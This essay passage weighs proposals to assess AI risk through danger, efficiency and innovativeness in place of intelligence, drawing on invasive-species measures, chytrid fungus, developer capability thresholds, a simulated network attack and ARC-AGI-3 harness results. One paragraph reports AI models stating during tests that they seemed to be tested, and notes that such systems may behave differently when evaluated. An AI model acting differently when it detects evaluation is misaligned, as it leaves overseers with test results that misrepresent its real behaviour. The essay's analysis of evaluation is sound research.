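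A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. It adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it follows the same rule all winter. With the other commitments fixed in its favor, it is an agent in the first frame but not in the second. Abel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. Zadeh was making the argument about open places more than sixty years before anyone proposed these criteria for AI risk.

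A property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometers per hour relative to the track, and both are facts. But physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, so people who use different frames can check each other's results. Abel and colleagues don't offer such a rule for agency, and they leave the exact mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

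In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Søgaard is also one of the three researchers who made the vacuity charge. They discuss a definition on which a mouse is directed toward cheese to the extent that its behavior fits the hypothesis that it is trying to get cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random fits the hypothesis as well as any other. The original definition comes with a proof that a system that can't affect a goal scores zero for it, but Rajcic and Søgaard think harder cases still depend on how we set up the model.

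Their conclusion doesn't carry over directly to danger. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and there may be no fact that settles this. But a dog that eats too much chocolate gets ill even though chocolate has no goals.

### Who may choose the frame

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. They suggest we might choose the frame that best helps us predict or explain behavior. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer one way to make part of the choice explicit. They describe a system either as a device, by listing which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by stating what it optimizes. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behavior.

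The answer still depends on the probabilities we start with. If the behavior is eight times as likely from an agent as from a device, an observer who starts with even odds ends up 89% confident that the system is an agent. An observer who starts at 10% ends up at 47%, and so still thinks the system is more likely to be a device. But anyone can see that the two disagree about the starting probability and how much that changes the result.

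Choosing the frame for danger is partly a moral decision, because whoever fills in y decides whose harm counts. A developer might ask whether its system is dangerous to paying customers, on its own servers, over the next month. A bank clerk might ask whether the system is dangerous to her savings or her job, in the offices that will use it, over ten years. The correct answer could be "no" to the developer's question and "yes" to the clerk's. The developer misleads people only if it reports its answer as "not dangerous" without saying to whom, where, and over what period.

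It therefore seems wrong to leave the choice entirely to the developer. The people exposed to a harm have a good claim to decide which harms and what period an assessment should cover. Engineers may know more about where the system will run, so they should help specify the environment. Once the harms, period and environment are specified, the answer no longer depends on anyone's choice.

### Fixing the relata of intelligence

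We can repair the concept of intelligence in the same way. We can say that x is more intelligent than z at tasks T, in environment e, with a certain amount of time and help, instead of just calling x intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues' own rubric allows such claims, and Sternberg and Curry already treat intelligence as relational.

We can compare how well two systems perform tasks even if, as a strict pluralist might reply, they never face the same task because each agent's problem is partly its own. As in the reply about danger, we can measure what happens to those affected. If two systems each repair 100 faulty programs for the same customer, she can count how many now work without knowing how either system repaired them. She might reasonably call this skill at repairing programs rather than intelligence, but that is a different objection from the charge of vacuity.

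If fixing the relata keeps danger from applying to everything, we might keep the concept of intelligence and fix its relata too. Oldenburg and colleagues can't reply that danger is relational, because intelligence would then be relational as well. They would have to show that we can learn something about AI risk from danger, efficiency and innovativeness that we can't learn from intelligence with its relata fixed.

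## Danger to other agents

Danger is the most promising of the three replacements, because people who worry about AI mostly worry about harm. But "dangerous" combines several ideas that people who study floods and earthquakes treat separately.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In the United Nations' disaster terminology, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people and property in places the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to harm, such as poverty or badly built houses. Disaster risk is the potential loss over a specific period, and it depends on the hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the community's capacity to cope.

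The simplest way to combine these factors is to multiply them. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding a village each year, 200 people live there, and a flood would kill 5% of them. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 200 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year. If half the villagers move to higher ground, or a warning system halves the share of people killed, the expected number falls to 0.05, even though the chance of a flood stays the same.

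Oldenburg and colleagues propose "danger for other agents", which could mean either hazard or risk. An AI model on a disconnected computer might be a serious hazard but pose almost no risk.

Sociologists have also asked how people come to see something as a risk. Boholm and Corvellec (2011), in *A relational theory of risk*, distinguish a "risk object", such as a dog, from an "object at risk", which is something people value, such as a child. A risk arises when someone connects the two, believing that the dog could harm the child in certain circumstances. On this theory risk is observer-dependent, since somebody has to value the child and make the connection.

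*The role of valuation practices for risk identification* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2015) describes a Swedish railway project in which about fifteen officials and consultants spent a day in March 2007 writing down risks on sticky notes. When someone asked whether heavy rain should count, an official replied that they should focus on what the planning could influence. The project team ended up with a list of 125 risks. Heavy rain could disrupt the building work whether or not anyone had listed it.

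This theory can be reconciled with the claim that danger doesn't depend on what anyone believes, because what people value determines only which losses they care about. Whether a dog would bite a child is a causal question, and Boholm and Corvellec themselves require that the risk object actually have the potential to threaten the object at risk. *Risk, Danger, and Trust* (2018) proposes amending their theory to recognize that some threatening relationships are dangerous rather than risky. An AI developer's list of risks partly reflects what the developer values and thinks it can control, so it may omit a harm because the developer doesn't care about the loss or doesn't think it can control the harm.

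### How ecologists measure an invader's impact

Ecologists already have a measure of danger that specifies who is dangerous to whom. When a foreign species arrives in a river, they want to know how much harm it will do to the species it eats. Dick, Laverty and colleagues (2017), in *Invader Relative Impact Potential*, compare it with a native species that eats the same things:

RIP = (FR of invader / FR of native) × (AB of invader / AB of native)

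FR is the most that one animal will eat in a given time. Researchers estimate it by offering more and more prey until the animal's consumption levels off. AB is abundance, the number of these animals in a given area. A result above 1 predicts that the invader will do more damage than the native species, and a result below 1 predicts less.

Suppose an invading crayfish eats 1.5 times as fast as the native crayfish in one lake and is 4 times as abundant. Its RIP is 1.5 × 4 = 6. In a colder lake, it still eats 1.5 times as fast but is only half as abundant as the native, so its RIP is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The invader is therefore more dangerous than the native in the first lake and less dangerous in the colder one.

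Dick and colleagues give an example from the River Lissan in Northern Ireland, where the freshwater shrimp *Gammarus pulex* replaced a native relative. The invader's maximum feeding rate on young mayflies was 17.76, against 12.96 for the native, and its density was 136 against 17. This gives an RIP of about 1.37 × 8 = 10.96. Most of the difference comes from the invader's higher density, since each invader eats about a third more than a native shrimp.

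These measurements vary a lot. When Dick and colleagues accounted for this variation, the average RIP rose to 20.68, with an 80% interval from 3.72 to 44.8. They could be almost certain that it was above 1, but the probability that it was above 10 was only about 60%.

Dick and colleagues also tested the measure on 22 pairs of invaders and natives. The invader ate faster in 18 of them, and its RIP was above 1 in all 22. They describe this as 100% predictive power, but every invader in the sample was already known to be harmful. Classifying every foreign species as harmful would also have been right in all 22 cases. They acknowledge the bias and ask for studies of harmless foreign species, which should score around 1 or lower.

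Comparing the harmful invaders with each other gives better evidence. Dick and colleagues compared the logarithm of the RIP with two independent scores for ecological damage in twelve of these species. The round goby, a fish, had the highest RIP, at about 680, and the Chinese mitten crab had the lowest, at about 2.8. The fitted lines account for about 70% of the variation in one set of damage scores and 60% in the other. The relationship is strong, but twelve species is a small sample.

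Strict pluralists can accept this measure, since it doesn't depend on whether the crayfish is cleverer than its rival. But it requires something to compare the newcomer with. Some islands had no native predator like the mammals that people introduced, and Dick and colleagues treat the lack of a counterpart as a warning sign in itself. The test may also miss the way an invader does its damage. For example, researchers can measure how gamba grass takes up nutrients, but the grass does its damage by changing how fires burn. *On the RIP*, which later developed the measure, adds that an invader's impact changes with its living and non-living surroundings.

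### The fungus that kills frogs

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* shows that something can be extremely dangerous with little or no intelligence. It has no nervous system, but it infects and thickens the skin of amphibians, which upsets the balance of water and salts in their bodies and can stop their hearts.

*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) attributes the decline of at least 501 amphibian species to chytrid disease, caused in all but one of them by the fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*. Ninety of the 501 are confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. The paper cites estimates that cats threaten 430 species and rodents 420. Cats are far better than the fungus at solving problems, but that is little help in predicting which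 of them threatens more species. Octopuses are also more intelligent than the fungus, and they are no danger to frogs.

The fungus is more dangerous to some amphibians than to others. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers had tested 2,525 amphibian species and found it in 1,375 of them, far more than are known to have declined. Scheele and colleagues found the worst declines among large-bodied species, in consistently wet regions and in species that depend on permanent water. They found no reported declines in Asia, where the fungus probably originated, although scientists know less about amphibian populations there. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* reports that some genetic lineages are less virulent than others, and that the fungus seems to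 live alongside its hosts in South Korea without causing mass die-offs.

The figure of 501 is disputed. In a comment on the study, Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce its ratings of the evidence from its published data. More than half of the ratings changed, and many fell from "multiple lines of evidence" to expert opinion alone. Scheele and colleagues replied in a *Response to Comment* (2020) that this approach was too narrow, and stood by their figure. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) had already found that scientists had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct species supposedly at risk from it.

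The exact number matters little here, because even a tenth of 501 would be more than the 23 bird species that Scheele and colleagues list for West Nile virus. So someone using a concept of danger can identify a serious threat that someone looking only for intelligence would miss.

But intelligence can still matter to danger. Human trade helped to spread the fungus, so part of its danger comes from the actions of a much more intelligent species. The fungus also can't make a new plan when conservationists start disinfecting their boots. It can get around a defense only if a suitable variant happens to evolve, while an intelligent opponent might look for another way in on the same day. Intelligence may therefore affect how long our defenses work, even if it isn't necessary for harm.

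### Whether danger can explain or predict harm

The main objection to using danger in place of intelligence is that danger names an outcome. If "dangerous" means "causes harm", then "the fungus killed the frogs because it was dangerous" explains no more than the claim by Molière's would-be doctor that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. We also cannot use the concept to predict what an untested system will do, because such a system has no record of harm.

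The fungus had done much of its harm before anyone could use that harm to forecast its danger. Amphibian declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists didn't discover the fungus until 1998.

A defender can reply that danger is a disposition, as fitness is on Mills and Beatty's account. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. We can also measure some dispositions before any harm occurs. Engineers crash cars with dummies inside to measure how dangerous the cars would be to people.

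This reply partly answers the complaint about forecasting. Researchers can measure a crayfish's appetite in a tank before it reaches a new river, and Dick and colleagues suggest estimating its likely abundance from its home range. But they tested their measure on invaders that were already established, so their results don't show how well it would have predicted the damage beforehand.

A forecast also needs enough tests, because a system that causes no harm in testing can still cause a lot of harm later. Suppose an AI system causes no harm in 1,000 independent trials. We can be about 95% confident that its true rate of harm in such conditions is below 0.3%, because a system with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of causing no harm in 1,000 trials. But if a million people each use the system once, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 harmful events.

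The tests must resemble real use as well. Crash-test engineers can choose a realistic speed, and the car won't perform better because someone is testing it. Some AI models have generated text during tests stating that they seemed to be in a test. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, its results predict its behavior elsewhere poorly.

The complaint about explanation is harder to answer. "The glass broke because it was fragile" gives a little information, since it suggests that the blow needn't have been very hard. A fuller explanation is that glass has tiny surface flaws, and cracks spread from them under stress. In the same way, the frogs died because their skin was damaged, and the mayflies declined because the invading shrimp were numerous and ate a lot. Calling the fungus or the shrimp dangerous adds little to either explanation.

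So danger is more useful as something to predict than as a cause to cite. To predict it, we need to know what a system can do, who will use it, how widely it will run and how well its potential victims can defend themselves. The first of these is a question about capability, so Oldenburg and colleagues can't use danger to avoid such questions. This doesn't settle whether a general measure of capability would predict danger better than separate tests for each task.

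### How developers define dangerous capabilities

AI developers already treat danger as a disposition, because they want to know about it before they release a model. They set thresholds in advance and test whether a model has reached them.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches Critical, the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

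Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The model might be helping a team with moderate resources and expert support in this case.

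OpenAI and Anthropic both describe what a model could do or help people do, and they choose these capabilities because of the harm that could follow, without waiting for it to happen. They also specify some details that the word "dangerous" leaves open. OpenAI specifies that the targets are well defended, and Anthropic specifies how skilled the people using the model are. "Significantly help" also requires a comparison with what those people could do without the model.

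These definitions don't mention intelligence, which supports the idea that one can analyze AI risk without the word. But each describes a capability, not only harm. A company that knew only how many deaths and how much damage to prevent wouldn't know what to test.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, it reported that a newer version of the model had finished in six of ten.

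With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. But even three successes show that the model could carry out a long attack by itself.

The simulation had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often use. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Since OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to well-defended targets, success in this simulation alone would not show that a model had reached it.

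These omissions make the attack easier than many real ones, but the test might also understate the danger. Real attackers can guide a model when it gets stuck, and they can try more than one company. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Repeated attempts on one alert company wouldn't be independent, though, because the first failure might lead it to close the gap the attacker was using.

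The result is therefore informative as a measure of danger to a particular sort of victim. A small firm with weak security has good reason to worry about it. A bank with a round-the-clock security team would learn much less from it, because the simulation included no such team.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Biology adds another complication because a person has to do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The tasks stood in for part of the work of producing a virus, and both groups could use the internet.

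People with access to the AI models weren't significantly more likely to complete the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped a fair amount, or even slightly hindered participants. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to beginners, but weak evidence against a modest one.

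The setting seems to matter a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models and tasks were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the setting. But answering correctly on a computer doesn't give a beginner manual skill, and someone who judged the danger from written tests alone could easily overestimate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

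Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and their results may not hold for later ones. The trial is more directly relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2 because its participants were beginners. An expert team already has much of the laboratory skill that beginners lack, so a model that gave beginners little help might still help experts with a problem they couldn't solve alone.

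## Efficiency given the environment and the agent

Oldenburg and colleagues propose "efficiency given the environment and agent features" as another property to study in place of intelligence. The natural definition of efficiency is success per unit of a resource, such as time, energy, data, actions or money. The biology trials measured how much AI models helped beginners, but not how much time or money the help took.

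We have to state which resource we are measuring because the ranking can depend on it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an index of difficult tasks. Argon generated about 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and Astra 27,000, so Astra was more efficient with text. But a task cost $1.99 with Argon and $3.26 with Astra, so Argon was more efficient with money. Google was selling Argon at half price, and at full price a task would cost $3.98, so Google could reverse the ranking by ending the discount, without changing the model.

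### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out an exact version of "given the environment and the agent" in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They thought perfect rationality was a hopeless standard for AI, because no real machine can always compute the best action in time. They proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment:

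l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the expected success of program l on machine M in environment E, and argmax gives the program with the highest V.

One of their examples is an automatic mail sorter. Suppose it has to read each address before the next letter arrives one second later. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, while a rough one reads 90% correctly in half a second. The rough program is better because the careful one misses every deadline. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program finishes in one second and is the better choice.

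Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They assume the mind uses whichever strategy has the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of the computation. Suppose searching for a better insurance policy saves you $100 after one hour, $150 after two and $170 after three, and you value an hour at $30. Your net gains are $70, $90 and $80, so you should stop after two hours.

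Maximizing savings per hour would mean stopping too early here, since the ratio is highest after one hour. Someone who maximizes a ratio may achieve very little by using very few resources, so a measure of efficiency needs either a minimum level of success or a deduction for the resources used, as in Lieder and Griffiths's formula.

Lieder and Griffiths use the formula to explain some apparent mistakes. When people estimate a quantity, they often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. Stopping early can be a sensible use of time if each further adjustment takes as long as the last but improves the estimate less.

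Oldenburg and colleagues cite this work in support of pluralism, because agents with different limits have different best strategies. But they also say realists hold that different systems may be optimal under different constraints. Both camps can therefore accept the mail sorter example, but they disagree about whether constraints and environments are similar enough across species for "optimal" to mean the same thing for each of them.

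### A rule that ignores most of the evidence

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein showed how much an agent can save by relying on its environment. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), they studied a rule called Take The Best, using the problem of deciding which of two German cities has more people. The rule has three steps:

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it.
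2. If you recognize both, go through the clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top soccer league. Stop at the first clue that favors one city and choose that city.
3. If no clue separates them, guess.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Take The Best got about 66% of the comparisons right, roughly the same as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. Take The Best looked up an average of about six of the ten available pieces of information.

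*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, later compared Take The Best with regression on 20 problems, including house prices and school dropout rates. Regression was more accurate on the data used to set up the two methods, by 77% to 75%. On new cases, Take The Best was more accurate, by 71% to 68%, and it used an average of 2.4 clues against regression's 7.7. Regression had fitted some chance patterns in the original data that didn't recur in the new cases.

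Take The Best works especially well when the clues differ greatly in importance. Suppose four clues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to only 7, so they can never outweigh the first, and ignoring them doesn't make the choice less accurate. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 6 and can outweigh the first, so the rule will sometimes choose the wrong city.

Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational if it fits the structure of its environment in this way. This is a pluralist idea, and Oldenburg and colleagues list his work among the traditions behind pluralism. But the evidence for it comes from giving two methods the same questions and counting correct answers, so a pluralist who rejects all comparisons between systems couldn't use it.

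### Efficiency at learning

A pocket calculator is extremely efficient at arithmetic but can't learn anything. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought this was why high scores at a single task are poor evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

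skill × difficulty of generalization / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains in training. The difficulty of generalization is how far the test goes beyond what the training would prepare the system for.

For example, suppose two programs reach a skill of 0.8 at a new game with a difficulty of 0.5. The first began with priors of 0.1 and gained 0.3 from experience, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second began with priors of 0.4 and gained 1.2 from experience, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.25. They play equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure because it needed less prior knowledge and experience.

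Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin use a different baseline in *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (2025), which extends Levin's wide concept of intelligence. They compare an organism with a blind search that moves at random:

K = log10(cost of blind search / cost of the organism's search)

A K of 1 means that the organism uses a tenth of the resources that blind search would, and a K of 2 means a hundredth. In their model of an amoeba crawling toward a chemical signal, blind search uses roughly 200 times as much as the amoeba, which gives a K of about 2.3. They also studied flatworms, whose heads disintegrate in water containing barium and grow back able to tolerate it. They estimate that blind search would need about 10^21 times as much as the flatworms, so K is about 21. They say they chose assumptions that would underestimate the organisms' intelligence.

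These numbers depend heavily on which possibilities the blind search must cover. If it must find the one right set of five genes among 20,000, there are about 2.7 × 10^19 possible sets. With six genes there are about 8.9 × 10^22, so K rises by 3.5 even though the worm's behavior hasn't changed. Beating blind search is also easy. A stone rolling downhill reaches the valley much sooner than a random walk would, so we need some other reason to say that the stone isn't searching.

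Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a third ratio, the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce divided by the length of the system's description in bits. A logic gate with two possible outputs and a 4-bit description scores 1/4, or 0.25. A multiplication table with 100 entries of 7 bits each scores lower, at about 6.64/700, or 0.01. Choi judges systems by how their scores change as the problems get larger. A table has to grow with the number of problems, but a short program for multiplication can handle numbers of any length, so its score keeps rising.

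### Whether efficiency replaces intelligence or defines it

Chollet, Choi, and Chis-Ciure and Levin all treat intelligence as efficiency. This is awkward for the proposal to study efficiency instead of intelligence, especially since Oldenburg and colleagues use Chollet's work as an example of realism. If a pluralist adopts his measure and drops only the word "intelligence", she has kept a realist's concept.

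She could reply that she means efficiency at doing a task, as with the mail sorter, not at learning one. That is a separate concept, which Coelho Mollo would probably call rationality. But it is less useful for judging risk, because a system that performs a known task efficiently may fail when the task changes. People who worry about AI want to know how quickly a system could learn to do something its developers never trained it to do, which is what Chollet's definition is about.

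The choice between replacing and defining is also not a sharp one, since on Carnap's view, as Chen describes it, defining a concept for science already means replacing the everyday one. Efficiency at learning could be the new concept, and people could go on calling it intelligence. It would not be vacuous, because it comes in degrees and some systems, including the calculator, have none. It would also need a stated range of tasks, so that no place in the relation is left open. Chollet accepts this and limits his measure to tasks that humans can learn.

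### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests based on his definition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the human baseline, h. An AI system that takes a actions gets this score for the level:

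S = min(1.15, h/a)^2

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, but the foundation stops a run at about five times the human number, where the score is 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

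The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring penalizes unguided exploration especially heavily.

A pluralist could accept the score for a single level, since it compares an AI system with people on the same puzzle and specifies the resource. She would object to averaging the scores and calling the result intelligence.

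A bigger problem is that the score leaves out most of what Chollet's definition corrects for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the two are the same only if the players start with similar knowledge, and the formula doesn't subtract anything for what a model learned in training. The foundation tries to deal with this by making every game new and keeping the scored games private. It has reason to worry, because when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the test, the model correctly matched numbers to the colors that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colors.

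### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra selects which notes to carry forward from one turn to the next, so each turn is a little like taking over a puzzle from someone who has left notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

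ARC Prize published both numbers because they measure different things. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it allows a fair comparison. The Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

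OpenAI had already complained about the effect of the harness, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with some technical setup. Astra's results support this. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

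The harness affected cost too. At the "high" setting, the same model, Astra, scored 54.8% for $40,705 with the Standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the Provider Adapter. That is about 1.3 percentage points per thousand dollars with the first harness and 5.3 with the second.

Whether Astra is more efficient than people depends on which resource is measured. At its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. But thinking doesn't count as an action, and that run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished. It also estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

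Later models can barely improve on 99.9%, so the test can no longer distinguish the best ones when they use such a harness. Astra isn't the only system to get this far. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

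### Correcting for too much

We can use the words "given the agent" to excuse any failure. Suppose a program sorts 60 letters a minute and the best program for the same machine would sort 80, so it is 75% efficient. Its programmer objects that he never heard of the best program's method. Without that method, the best possible rate is 65, and his program is 92% efficient. If we also exclude every other program he wouldn't have thought of, only his own is left, and it is 100% efficient.

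We can do the same for any animal. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road has a tiny brain, a short life and ancestors that never saw asphalt. If we correct for all of this, it probably did as well as a mayfly could. Natural selection tends to remove wasteful habits that a species could easily lose, so the faults that remain often look like limits. Nearly every evolved agent would then count as efficient, and the charge of vacuity would apply to efficiency too. Oldenburg and colleagues come close to predicting this when they say that comparing a system with its exact pairing of agent and environment means comparing it with itself.

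Bounded optimality avoids the problem by holding the machine and the environment fixed while letting the program vary. This makes the standard demanding, since almost any program in use could be better. Russell and Subramanian also defined an easier standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine.

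This is harder to apply to animals, because learning changes the connections in a brain and there is no clear line between its machine and its program. Lieder and Griffiths face a related danger, because they revise their model of a person's limits whenever it doesn't fit what people do. If they kept adding limits until every mistake looked optimal, no behavior could count against the theory. One safeguard is to measure a limit separately before using it to explain a mistake, for instance by timing each step of a calculation.

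AI systems are easier to judge because engineers can run two programs on the same chips, but the engineers still have to decide what belongs to the agent. Astra's 62.7% may be close to the best it can do if forgetting its earlier reasoning is one of its fixed limits. But 62.7% is a poor result if the harness is part of the system and OpenAI's customers can change it.

### Efficient but harmless

A solar-powered calculator uses almost no energy and threatens nobody, so efficiency alone isn't a sign of danger. It matters because cost limits how often people can run a system:

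expected harm = (budget / cost per run) × expected harm per run

For the calculator, the last term is practically zero, and adding more calculators doesn't change that. For a system that can do harm, a lower price has much the same effect as a larger budget. Suppose a criminal has $10,000, and each attempt to break into a different company costs $1,000 and has an independent 5% chance of success. He can afford ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If the price falls to $100, he can afford a hundred attempts, and the chance rises to over 99%, even though the system is no better at breaking into companies.

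Price also affects who can use a system. An attack that costs $1,000,000 is mostly a threat from governments and large criminal groups, but a bored teenager could pay for one that costs $50. An invasive shrimp's abundance depends on food and breeding, while an AI system's depends largely on what a copy costs to run and who is allowed to run one. At Argon's launch price, $1,000,000 would pay for about 500,000 of Artificial Analysis' tasks, and at full price about half as many. But Google had released Argon only to selected users, so the price made no difference to anyone else.

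Cheaper AI systems help defenders too. A small company that couldn't afford a security team might be able to pay for a system that checks its software every night. Whether the lower price makes the company safer depends on who makes more use of the system, the company or its attackers.

Efficiency in actions can also matter even when price is the same. Many security systems raise an alarm after repeated failures, such as a series of wrong passwords. An attacker that needs three attempts gives much less warning than one that needs three hundred, even if both cost the same to run.

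## Innovativeness compared with other agents

Oldenburg and colleagues propose "innovativeness in comparison with other agents" alongside danger and efficiency. There is good reason to care about it. A company can set an alarm for repeated wrong passwords because it knows that attackers guess passwords, but it can't do the same for a method nobody has thought of yet.

### New to whom?

An innovation has to work, and the innovator can't simply have copied it. A random string of forty letters is almost certainly new, but it isn't an innovation because it is no use to anyone. A child who learns long division from her teacher isn't innovating either, since someone else invented the useful skill she gains.

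Even then, "new" is ambiguous. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. A girl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative only in the first sense, because the ancient Greeks already knew this. Only historical creativity involves a comparison with other agents, since to establish it we would have to know what everyone else had thought of, whereas we could establish the girl's psychological creativity by studying only her.

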